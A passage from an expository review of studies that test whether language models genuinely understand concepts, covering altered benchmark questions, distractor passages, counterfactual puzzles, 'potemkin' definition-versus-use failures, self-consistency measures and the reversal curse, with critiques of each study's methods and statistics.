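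A tester can delete a number from an arithmetic problem, so that the right response is to say that it has no answer. Golsefid (2026) tried this in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, using grade-school problems and four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini. The models identified 92% to 95% of the problems with missing information. When a problem instead contained an impossible premise, three of the models objected only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic. But the instructions required a number at the end, so some of these answers may result from following instructions rather than failing to detect the impossibility.

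### Taking away the right option

A model that has learned to associate "60 miles in 90 minutes" with "40" will have trouble when "40 miles an hour" is no longer among the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, by replacing the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer in 68 of them, and six models answered both the original and the changed version of those 68.

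All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three each got between 18 and 25 fewer right. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would have done equally well on both versions, because the medical content hadn't changed.

That argument is too strong, because the altered question can be harder even for a doctor. In one of the study's examples, the original answer is "Reassurance". A doctor can choose it just by seeing that it is better than the other options, but to choose "None of the other answers", the doctor has to be sure that every other option is wrong, which is harder when several are defensible. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how many marks people would have lost. The drop from 55 to 29 is probably too large for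 the added difficulty to explain all of it, but the drop from 63 to 57 may not be. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models in the study, lost the least. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't describe current ones.

Some models may also favour or avoid "none of these" whatever the question. To check for this, *VGenST-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark, adds "None of these" as an extra wrong option in one version of each question and replaces the right option with it in another. A model that understands the question should reject the phrase in the first version and choose it in the second. A model that always chooses the phrase, or always avoids it, will get at least one version wrong.

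### New names and numbers

The best-known experiment with altered questions is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They took 100 grade-school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reproduce one of these, in which someone peels n₁ pieces of food a minute and sautés n₂ pieces in t minutes. The time needed to peel and sauté a larger total is

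total ÷ n₁ + (total ÷ n₂) × t.

Peeling 120 onions at 8 a minute and sautéing them at 40 every 12 minutes takes 15 + 36 = 51 minutes. Mirzadeh and colleagues filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 variants to 25 models, which consistently scored lower on them than on the original 100 problems. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and lacked genuine reasoning. Their paper became a standard reference for sceptics.

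In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and found much weaker evidence. Their main objection is that 5,000 variants aren't 5,000 independent tests. A model that misunderstands the onion problem may get all 50 versions wrong for the same reason, so we learn little more from those 50 errors than from one.

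They used a statistical model that gives each of the 100 problems its own level of difficulty, and then estimated whether variants are harder than originals once that is taken into account:

log odds of a right answer = starting level for the problem + effect of being a variant.

To see how much the result depended on the particular problems, they repeated the analysis 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 problems at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. They called an effect significant if it pointed the same way in more than 97.5% of the repetitions that ran properly.

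Only 8 of the 20 models passed this test, and about one would pass by luck alone. This undermines the claim that the whole group of models failed in the same way. It doesn't prove that the other 12 were unaffected, because 100 problems may be too few to detect a small drop.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range didn't increase significantly. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the two sets by as much as 12 percentage points. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder even for someone who understands the problem.

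To allow for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. The train question, with 60 and 90, gets 1.78 + 1.95, or about 3.7. With 6,000 and 9,000 it would get about 7.7. Once they included this measure, being a variant no longer had a significant effect for four of the eight models.

The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, no longer did worse on the variants when it could write a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that it struggled with arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than the one Mirzadeh and colleagues had given for all the models, which was that they relied on patterns learned from the training data.

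The re-evaluation covered only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and left out OpenAI's four proprietary models from the original study. It also didn't retest the variants to which Mirzadeh and colleagues had added an irrelevant clause. Those variants produced by far the largest drops, up to 65%.

Newer models have less trouble with changed names and numbers. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. The model answered 97.9% of the original problems and 96.6% of the altered ones correctly. It got 18 problems right only in the original version and 5 right only in the altered version.

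### The same question in other words

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact recall that typically survives only small surface changes. But in Singh's experiment, rewording the questions made little difference to memorised answers. Rewording therefore does not always expose memorisation, and an answer that stays the same is only weak evidence against it. If the answer changes, that raises doubt about how well the model understands the question.

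In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They used automatic checks to remove paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning, then had 13 models answer the rest. Average scores usually changed by less than five points, but the verdicts on individual questions changed much more. The researchers compared the verdict on each original question with the most common verdict across its different wordings. Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA by either measure, but the verdict differed for 23% of the questions. Its score stayed the same because it gained as many right answers as it lost, and some of the other changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the graders counted separately.

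The figures above 23% come from very small models. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the verdict differed for only about 3% of the problems, although at least one wording produced a different verdict from the others for 15% of the problems.

Some of that 15% may be due to faulty paraphrases. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases. If 4% of paraphrases are faulty and each problem has five, then 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, of problems have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter screening left their conclusions unchanged, so faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain the whole 15%. But a tester who counts every problem with at least one discrepancy will also count some paraphrasing errors.

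### Adding something that doesn't matter

When asked for a train's average speed, someone who understands the concept will ignore a sentence about how long the train took last year. Golsefid added irrelevant but plausible sentences to the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. On a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, o4-mini scored 97%, compared with 98% on the unaltered problems. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, fell from 89% to 68%. A capable model can evidently learn to ignore irrelevant text in school arithmetic.

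*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tests models on a harder subject. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer, and kept them private so that models couldn't train on them. Each problem also had a version with a misleading passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't change the answer. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one.

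When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, accuracy was 62.2% on the clean problems and 49.1% on those with the passage. Without the request, accuracy was 55.2% and 43.6%. Overall, the passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default before answering were more accurate than the others, but the passage still lowered their accuracy by 11 points. The drop was 14 points for models with no reasoning mode, though the difference between the two drops is small enough that it could be due to chance.

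The average understates the damage to problems the models could solve. In about a fifth of the combinations of model and problem, the model never got the clean version right, so the passage couldn't lower its score. Without those combinations, the average loss is 17 points.

The experiment is good evidence that the models often got the clean problems right only because there were no distractions. It less clearly shows a lack of understanding, since it tested only models, not people. Economics students also assume that examiners include information for a reason, and some would no doubt try to use the irrelevant passage. A student who did would not fully understand which facts matter in the problem, but might still understand a good deal of economics.

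### New rules and altered puzzles

Unlike the variants so far, a counterfactual variant changes the rule itself, so a model that follows its usual routine will get the answer wrong. The 45-minute hour is one example, and arithmetic in base nine is another. In base nine, the number after 8 is written 10, so 45 + 38 is 84 instead of 83. Someone who understands carrying can work this out, perhaps slowly, but someone who has only memorised sums will say 83. Golsefid cites a 2024 study of such tasks by Wu and colleagues as evidence that models can solve familiar problems by matching patterns that fail when the problem changes.

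Testers can do something similar with famous puzzles. In the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use with young children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble has moved. This test appears many times in any large model's training data. If a tester changes the story so that Sally knows the marble has moved, a model that repeats the famous answer will be wrong.

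A 2023 critique showed that small changes of this kind caused GPT-3 to fail. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote 14 new stories on the same principles, so that the models couldn't have seen them, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. It got full marks on all the stories of this kind when reasoning was on.

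The four models did well on ten of the stories, but nearly all failed the other four. In one of those, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong, presumably because the flower would be in plain view on the suitcase when Adu walked in.

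Claude's remark sounds like an admission that it was pattern matching, but de Haan and colleagues suggest that the change may be obvious only to someone who pictures the room, which a model working from text may not do. On that view, the model understands false beliefs but missed a fact about the scene. Stating in the story that Adu can see the flower from the door would help tell these explanations apart. A model that had only missed that detail should then answer correctly, while one reciting the famous answer should still say the chest.

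### When the variant is at fault

Any inference from a failed variant assumes that the variant is a fair question. In one GSM-Symbolic problem that Kutakh reproduces, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn. He buys another 60 cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". If this means 40 fewer than the 60 he bought, he buys 20 corns and ends up with 200 items. If it means 40 fewer than the 100 cannolis he now has, he buys 60 corns and ends up with 240. On altered versions of this problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 2 times out of 11 when it reasoned in words and 9 times out of 11 when it wrote a program. Because the wording is ambiguous, it is hard to say how many of those failures were mistakes in reasoning.

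The choice of variants also affects the result. Mondorf and colleagues compared random variants from the GSM-Symbolic templates with variants they searched for that a model was likely to fail. To find these, they measured how far the model's written solution strayed from its correct solutions to other versions of the problem. Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy was 2.2% lower on random variants than on the original problems, and 9.0% lower on the variants found by the search. For Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were 9.7% and 17.6%.

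A search like this is a good way to find strange exceptions that a random sample might never reveal, such as a model that accepts any three-line poem about a frog as a haiku. But it is designed to collect the hardest cases, and many of the errors it finds are arithmetic slips. The 9.0% drop therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would fail on ordinary variants.

The simplest safeguard is to give the variants to people who understand the subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model which only recites the famous answer gets an altered puzzle right 5% of the time. How much a model's answer shows then depends on how well test-takers who do understand the concept cope with the alteration:

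| Success rate of those who understand | 50% probability of understanding after a right answer | 50% probability of understanding after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 34% |

A right answer is strong evidence of understanding in both rows, because a model reciting the famous answer would almost never give it. A wrong answer is strong evidence against understanding only if people who understand the concept nearly always solve the puzzle.

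## Asking the model to use what it can define

A tester can also ask a model to define a concept and then to use it. A correct definition on its own is weak evidence of understanding. The definition of a haiku, for example, is on thousands of web pages, so a model can reproduce it from memory. Suppose that models define a concept correctly 99% of the time when they understand it and 90% of the time when they don't. A correct definition then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Using the concept is a better test, because a model can't have memorised whether a poem written this morning is a haiku.

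Mancoridis and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in the paper that introduced keystone sets. A keystone set is a small set of questions that a person would answer entirely correctly only if they understood the concept. They treated a correct definition as a keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They then counted how often models that defined a concept correctly went on to misuse it.

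### Thirty-two concepts and four tasks

The experiment covered 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, they assessed its performance on three further tasks: classification, generation and editing.

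Strict dominance, one of the game theory concepts, shows what the tasks involve. A strategy is strictly dominant if it gives a player a better result than any alternative, whatever the other players do. Suppose that Ann chooses Top or Bottom, Ben chooses Left or Right, and Ann receives these payoffs:

| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Top** | 4 | 3 |
| **Ann plays Bottom** | 2 | 1 |

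A classification question might be whether Top is strictly dominant for Ann. It is, because 4 is more than 2 and 3 is more than 1. A generation task might be to write a new game in which both players have a strictly dominant strategy. An editing task might be to change the game so that Top is no longer strictly dominant. Replacing the 3 with a 0 would work, because Bottom would then be better for Ann when Ben plays Right.

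For classification, the researchers wrote some of the literary examples themselves and took others from poetry competitions too recent to be in the models' training data. Economics PhD students supplied the games. For the psychological biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority view became the label. In the other two tasks, the researchers graded the answers about literature, a program graded those about games, and psychologists graded those about biases.

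Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked for the missing last word of the third line. GPT-4o chose "soft", but when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no. GPT-4o also explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. But when given a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a length for the missing side that was not between 5 and 9, as the rule requires.

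### Reading the failure rates

The paper's main measure is the potemkin rate, the proportion of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. Over all seven models, the rate was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (One table in the conference version gives 0.44 for classification, but the individual models' rates average 0.55.)

These three numbers aren't on the same scale. A model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task:

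potemkin rate for classification = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

The potemkin rate for classification is twice the error rate, so guessing gives a rate of 1. The models' rate of 0.55 means they misclassified about 28% of the examples. The rates for generation and editing are ordinary error rates, so the models failed 40% of those tasks. Classification has the highest potemkin rate, although the models made the fewest errors on it.

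*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reasonably objects that doubling makes the results harder to interpret. But the post then halves all three columns, giving error rates of 28%, 20% and 20%, while the caption of the original table says that only the classification values were scaled. The breakdown by subject confirms this. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL each have a rate of 1.00 for generating games, with a standard error of zero, as one would expect if every answer was wrong, but not if half were. The post's figures for generation and editing are therefore half what they should be.

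The averages also hide large differences between subjects. This table gives ordinary error rates, averaged over the seven models:

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory has the lowest error rate for classification and by far the highest for generation. It also largely determines the overall editing figure, because 630 of the 791 edited answers came from game theory. A different mix of subjects would have produced different overall rates.

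Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that one definition is too short an exam. They simulated longer exams in which a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly. A model that passed counted as understanding if it then answered ten more questions correctly. The share of cases that met this standard rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% with four examples added. The standard is demanding, however, because a test-taker with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time.

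### Whether people would do better

The experiment had no human participants to compare with the models. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't fail the tasks, but they support this with examples they selected to show mistakes that people typically wouldn't make. The LessWrong post contains a guess that people's error rate would be below 20% or 30%, and calls it unfortunate that nobody measured it.

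The missing human error rate matters because a mistake is strong evidence against understanding only if people who understand the concept rarely make it. That rate could be above 20%, since people in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment got 29% of the everyday scenarios wrong, though those tasks were different.

The post also points out that people memorise definitions and standard problems without understanding them. Physics teachers have a well-known test for this, the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. Its multiple-choice questions use everyday language and require no calculation, and many of the wrong options are common student beliefs. One question is about a collision between a heavy truck and a small car. By Newton's third law, each exerts the same force on the other, but many students answer that the truck exerts more.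 A student can learn which formula suits which type of problem and still believe this. The physicist Eric Mazur gave the test to his Harvard students and found that many who could solve standard textbook problems had trouble with these simpler questions.

A correct definition is therefore not a reliable keystone even for people, since a student can recite Newton's third law and still get the truck question wrong. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim that no person would define a concept correctly and then misapply it, but such students are evidence against that claim. Still, their mistakes are predictable enough for the test's designers to offer them as answer options, whereas few teachers would expect a student who can explain rhyme schemes to rhyme "out" with "soft". Models could therefore misunderstand concepts in unfamiliar ways, even if people also often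 misapply concepts they can define.

Some of the labels are also debatable, especially for the psychological biases. In one Reddit post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend hides her phone from him. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives. Reasonable people could disagree, and a two-to-one vote was enough to settle the label. If the majority was wrong about 10% of the posts, a model that judged every post correctly would be marked wrong on 10% of them, and doubling that error rate gives a potemkin rate of 0.20.

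The difference between classification and generation suggests the same thing. The psychologists rejected only 16% of the examples of biases that the models wrote, but the models disagreed with the psychologists' labels for 35% of the Reddit posts. Someone who writes an example can make the bias obvious, whereas a real post leaves much unsaid, so ambiguous posts could account for a good part of the 35%.

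The game-writing tasks have a different problem. A program marked an answer wrong if it broke any of several conditions, some of which had little to do with the concept. For example, a model might have to write a three-by-three game with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) and use each number only once. A model that understood Pareto optimality could still fail by repeating a number.

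The instructions for symmetric games in the paper's appendix seem impossible to follow. They require every number in the payoff table to be unique, regardless of which player receives it. But in a symmetric game, two players who choose the same strategy get the same payoff, so at least one number has to appear twice. This affects at most seven of the 63 games, far too few to explain an error rate of 71%, but it shows why someone should attempt the tasks before using them to judge a model.

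### Models that reject their own examples

A tester can avoid disputed labels by asking a model to grade its own work. Ananya describes an experiment, presented in 2024, in which GPT-4 and other models often failed to answer questions about AI-generated text or images. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, called this a paradox because people generally have to understand something before they can write about it correctly.

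Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each of their 32 concepts. In a separate query, they showed the model each of its answers and asked whether that answer was an example of the concept. A model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and then deny that they are one. The researchers call this incoherence. They doubled these scores too, so the overall score of 0.22 means the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 2%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself 52% of the time, which is no better than chance.

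The researchers conclude that models misuse concepts partly because they have conflicting notions of them. This could explain many of GPT-4o's failures, but it doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1, which hardly ever contradicted itself and still failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. It may have had a consistent but wrong idea of some concepts, or it may have understood them and struggled with the extra conditions.

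A second automated test started from MMLU questions. When a model answered one correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions and answer them, then write a second version of each answer with a subtle error. The model then graded both versions in separate queries. The researchers counted a failure whenever it rejected an answer meant to be right or accepted one meant to be wrong. The overall score, again double the failure rate, was 0.62, so the models failed 31% of the time.

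In one case, a Claude model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about someone whose father's grandfather was the brother of your mother's grandfather, and answered that the two of you are third cousins. When grading this answer, the model marked it wrong, but it was right, because your great-grandfather and theirs were brothers.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that every failure shows a mistake in either the answer or the grading, and that the test misses cases where a model writes a wrong answer and then approves it. But a mistake isn't always a misunderstanding, so the score is better read as a measure of how often a model made a mistake in answering or grading. A person who understands family trees may overlook a subtle error, especially one planted to be hard to spot. A model can also count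 as failing when it grades correctly, if it tried to plant an error but accidentally left the answer correct.

The planted errors may also help explain a result that puzzled the LessWrong critic. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself on less than 2% of its own examples but failed 33% of the time on the second test. Saying whether a pair of words is a slant rhyme is much easier than finding a subtle error in a worked answer. Because the paper gives one combined score for right answers and planted errors, readers can't check how much of the 33% came from the planted errors.

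### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, apart from the Claude model in the cousin example, so the potemkin rates don't describe current models. Two papers from 2026 test newer models in related ways, though neither repeats the original benchmark.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests three models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on documents that give ordinary words special meanings, such as a contract that defines a familiar term more narrowly than everyday English does. In the contract tests, a model that saw a passage without the definition could give an answer that fit the passage but was wrong under the contract as a whole. It answered correctly once it saw the definition. Accuracy was 95% when another model drafted a definition from the source document, close to the result with the contract's own definition, but only 71% when the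 model wrote one from prior knowledge.

These results suggest that newer models can apply an unfamiliar definition when they are given it, and that missing information causes some of their mistakes. But following a definition they are given is easier than recalling one and working out what it implies, so the results don't show that the gap between defining and using concepts has closed.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, also had models judge their own work. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Each model read a benchmark question and named the concept the question depended on. The model then produced something meant to have a certain property and, in a separate query, judged whether it did. They call the rate of agreement generator–evaluator self-consistency. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they counted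 only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

The 12 tests fall into three families. In the multiple-choice family, a model rewrites a question so that a different option becomes correct, then tries to answer it. If the original asks for 3 + 5 and offers 8, 9, 10 and 11, the model might change the sum to 3 + 15 and add the option "none of the above". GPT-5.2 picked "none of the above" in only about 30% of the questions it had rewritten this way, though the sample was small. A mismatch between the intended answer and the model's choice can mean that the model answered badly, or that it rewrote the question badly and left a correct option in place.

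Another family of tests concerns explanations. A model might have to give a right answer with a wrong explanation, such as "4, because adding two and two gives five", and later say whether the answer is right and the explanation wrong. The remaining tests concern examples and properties. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line at a football stadium as an example of a concept and listed its attributes, including that it was clearly marked and strategically important, but later denied that the example had all of them.

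Agreement varied widely. On average, the models accepted 94% of the examples they had written to be valid. But when they had deliberately written an incomplete explanation for a right answer, they recognised it as incomplete only 46% of the time. Repeating 200 checks five times gave the same verdict in about 92% of runs, so most of the variation wasn't random.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

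A model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, the imaginary model that accepts any three-line poem about a frog as a haiku might write three four-syllable lines about a frog when asked for a haiku. If asked later whether the poem is a haiku, it would say yes. The test can't reveal the mistake because the model uses the same wrong interpretation both times.

A habit of saying yes has the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model which understands a concept approves its own examples 95% of the time. How much an approval counts depends on what a model without understanding would do:

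| If the model does not understand, it … | Chance that it approves its own example | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|
| applies the concept unpredictably | 50% | 1.9 |
| has a consistent misconception | 95% | 1 |
| says yes to everything | 100% | 0.95 |

An approval is at best modest evidence of understanding, but a rejection can be much stronger evidence against it. If the only alternative is a model that applies the concept unpredictably, a rejection is one tenth as likely from a model that understands the concept as from one that doesn't (0.05 ÷ 0.50).

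The 2026 tests are especially vulnerable to the second problem. Ten of the 12 end with a yes-or-no question, and "yes" always counts as consistent. For example, when a model has written an invalid example, it is asked whether the example is invalid. Mancoridis and Hitzig adjust their scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but they define chance as saying yes half the time. A model that always said yes would therefore score 1 on all ten tests. If it guessed on the two multiple-choice tests and scored 0 on them, its average would be 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. The models tested averaged 0.66 on the medical concepts described below, so a model that understood nothing could have beaten them. The researchers acknowledge that more work is needed to separate self-consistency from a tendency to agree.

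The 2025 version of the test didn't have this weakness. Models had to answer whether each item was an example, and half of the items were supposed to be non-examples, so a model that always answered yes would have contradicted itself half the time. GPT-4o did badly on that version, contradicting itself in 32% of cases, but it was among the more consistent models on several of the 2026 tests. A tendency to answer yes would produce this pattern. The two studies used different concepts and instructions, so the pattern doesn't prove that GPT-4o has this tendency. An easy way to check would be to mix questions whose right answer is "yes" with questions whose right answer is "no".

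A model can also look inconsistent because it judges strictly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always recognised when a list it had written contained a false attribute, but it accepted only 39% of the lists meant to contain only true ones. It may have written poor lists and been right to reject them. Without an independent check of the lists, a low score doesn't show whether the model wrote bad lists or wrongly rejected good ones.

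### Consistent models and clinical mistakes

Software that relies on a model to check its own work seems to need a self-consistent model. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether such models are also more reliable, using 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations. In one, a patient's seizures had increased from once a month to once or twice a week. The model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", but the clinicians thought the patient needed help the same day.

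The analysis covered nine of the ten models and 49 medical concepts, such as epilepsy and triage, which is deciding how urgently a patient needs care. For each model and concept, the researchers calculated the proportion Y of the confirmed mistakes that the model repeated. They related it to the model's accuracy A on medical exam questions about the concept and to its self-consistency C:

log odds of Y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C.

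The estimate for β₂ was 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. If self-consistency rises by 0.2 and exam accuracy stays the same, the odds of repeating a mistake go up by a factor of e^(0.2 × 1.116), or about 1.25. A model that would have repeated 30% of the mistakes would then repeat about 35%. Higher exam accuracy went with fewer mistakes.

The 440 combinations of model and concept aren't 440 independent observations, because results for the same model tend to resemble each other, as do results for the same concept. After correcting for both, the researchers got a p-value of 0.036, meaning that an association at least this strong would appear about 3.6% of the time if there were no real link. But the estimate rests mainly on differences between only nine models, and corrections of this kind can make results look more certain than they are when there are so few groups.

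The link disappeared when the researchers compared concepts within the same model, with the coefficient falling to 0.147 (p = 0.66). Knowing that a model is more consistent about epilepsy than about triage therefore doesn't help predict which it will handle worse. If consistency itself caused mistakes, the link might also appear within models. The result fits better with a general difference between models, such as how readily they approve whatever they are shown, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect within models.

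The result also depended heavily on the test with incomplete explanations. Without it, the coefficient fell to 0.617 and the p-value rose to 0.236. This test is clearly related to the clinical mistakes, many of which involved leaving out a warning or failing to stress how urgent a problem was. But to count as consistent on it, a model has to recognise that its explanation is incomplete, and a model that is good at this would presumably leave out fewer warnings, not more. A habit of saying yes would explain the result more easily, since "yes" is again the consistent answer.

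The study is observational, so other differences between the models could also be responsible. An older model might be both quicker to agree and worse at recognising emergencies, and exam accuracy wouldn't fully account for that. The mistakes were a selected set, so a model that repeats more of them doesn't necessarily make more mistakes with patients overall. A more direct experiment would train copies of one model to be more or less willing to approve their own answers, then compare how often they repeat the clinical mistakes.

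## Testing whether separate facts hang together

A model can approve its own bad examples because it makes the same mistake twice. A tester can look for such mistakes by asking different questions whose right answers constrain one another. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and that New South Wales surrounds Canberra, can work out which state surrounds the Australian capital. Their knowledge is integrated, meaning that learning or changing one part changes the answers that depend on it. A model that had only stored sentences might state both facts and still miss the conclusion.

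### Six questions about one fact

A model with integrated knowledge of a fact should also be able to answer questions that reverse it, negate it, draw out its consequences or combine it with other facts. The last column of the table below gives the right answers in an imaginary world where Australia's capital is Melbourne.

| Question | Right answer | If the capital were Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
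| **Direct:** What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Melbourne |
| **Reversal:** Canberra is the capital of which country? | Australia | None |
| **Negation:** Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia? | No | Yes |
| **Consequence:** In which city would you expect to find most foreign embassies to Australia? | Canberra | Melbourne |
| **Combination:** Which state surrounds Australia's capital? | New South Wales | Victoria |
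| **Probability:** How likely is it that the capital is either Canberra or Sydney? | Close to 100%, and no lower than for Canberra alone | Close to 0% |

The six questions in this set each test something different, whereas a paraphrase test rewords a single question. The set is still a weak test for a famous fact, because the answer to every question may have been in the model's training data. Researchers therefore often use obscure or invented facts.

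### Facts in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, further trained GPT-3 on sentences about fictitious celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. The researchers then gave the model a description and asked for the name. The model was right 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description first, but never when they had put the name first. In the latter case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

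Models easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. The failure concerned facts learned in training, so the model had not simply failed to grasp that the first statement implies the second.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the 1,573 pairs it got right, they then gave it the parent's name and asked for the celebrity, and it answered correctly only 33% of the time. GPT-4 may have refused some questions because it was trained to protect people's privacy, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap between the two directions.

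A tester has to check that the reversed question is fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" doesn't always produce a valid inverse. "Canberra is a city" doesn't imply that any given city is Canberra, and a parent may have several children, so a question asking for the parent's child may have more than one correct answer.

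Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. Recent models have a smaller gap between direct and reversed questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article. When GPT-5 had to reply immediately, it could answer direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and reversed questions for 74%. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

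The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they couldn't reliably answer in both directions for 26% to 34% of the facts, but with reasoning this fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning let models answer correctly about 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helped models recall facts they had already stored.

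In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. But a model that stores the association in only one direction could also recognise the right answer. If Tom Cruise is one of the options for "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", the model can choose him because it knows that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

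An English–French dictionary similarly contains the information needed to translate a French word into English, but finding the right entry takes a long search. A model could do part of such a search in written reasoning by proposing candidates and checking them. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found two other ways reasoning helps with single facts. The extra text gives a model more computation regardless of its content, and related facts in the text can help the model recall the answer.

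The language of a question also affects recall. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) asked models questions in 17 languages. Reasoning in the question's own language raised accuracy by 6 or 7 percentage points on two benchmarks. Letting the model consider where the fact came from and choose a language to reason in raised it by 15 or 16 points. So a model that answers wrongly in English may still be able to recall the fact in another language, such as Japanese.

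### Joining two facts

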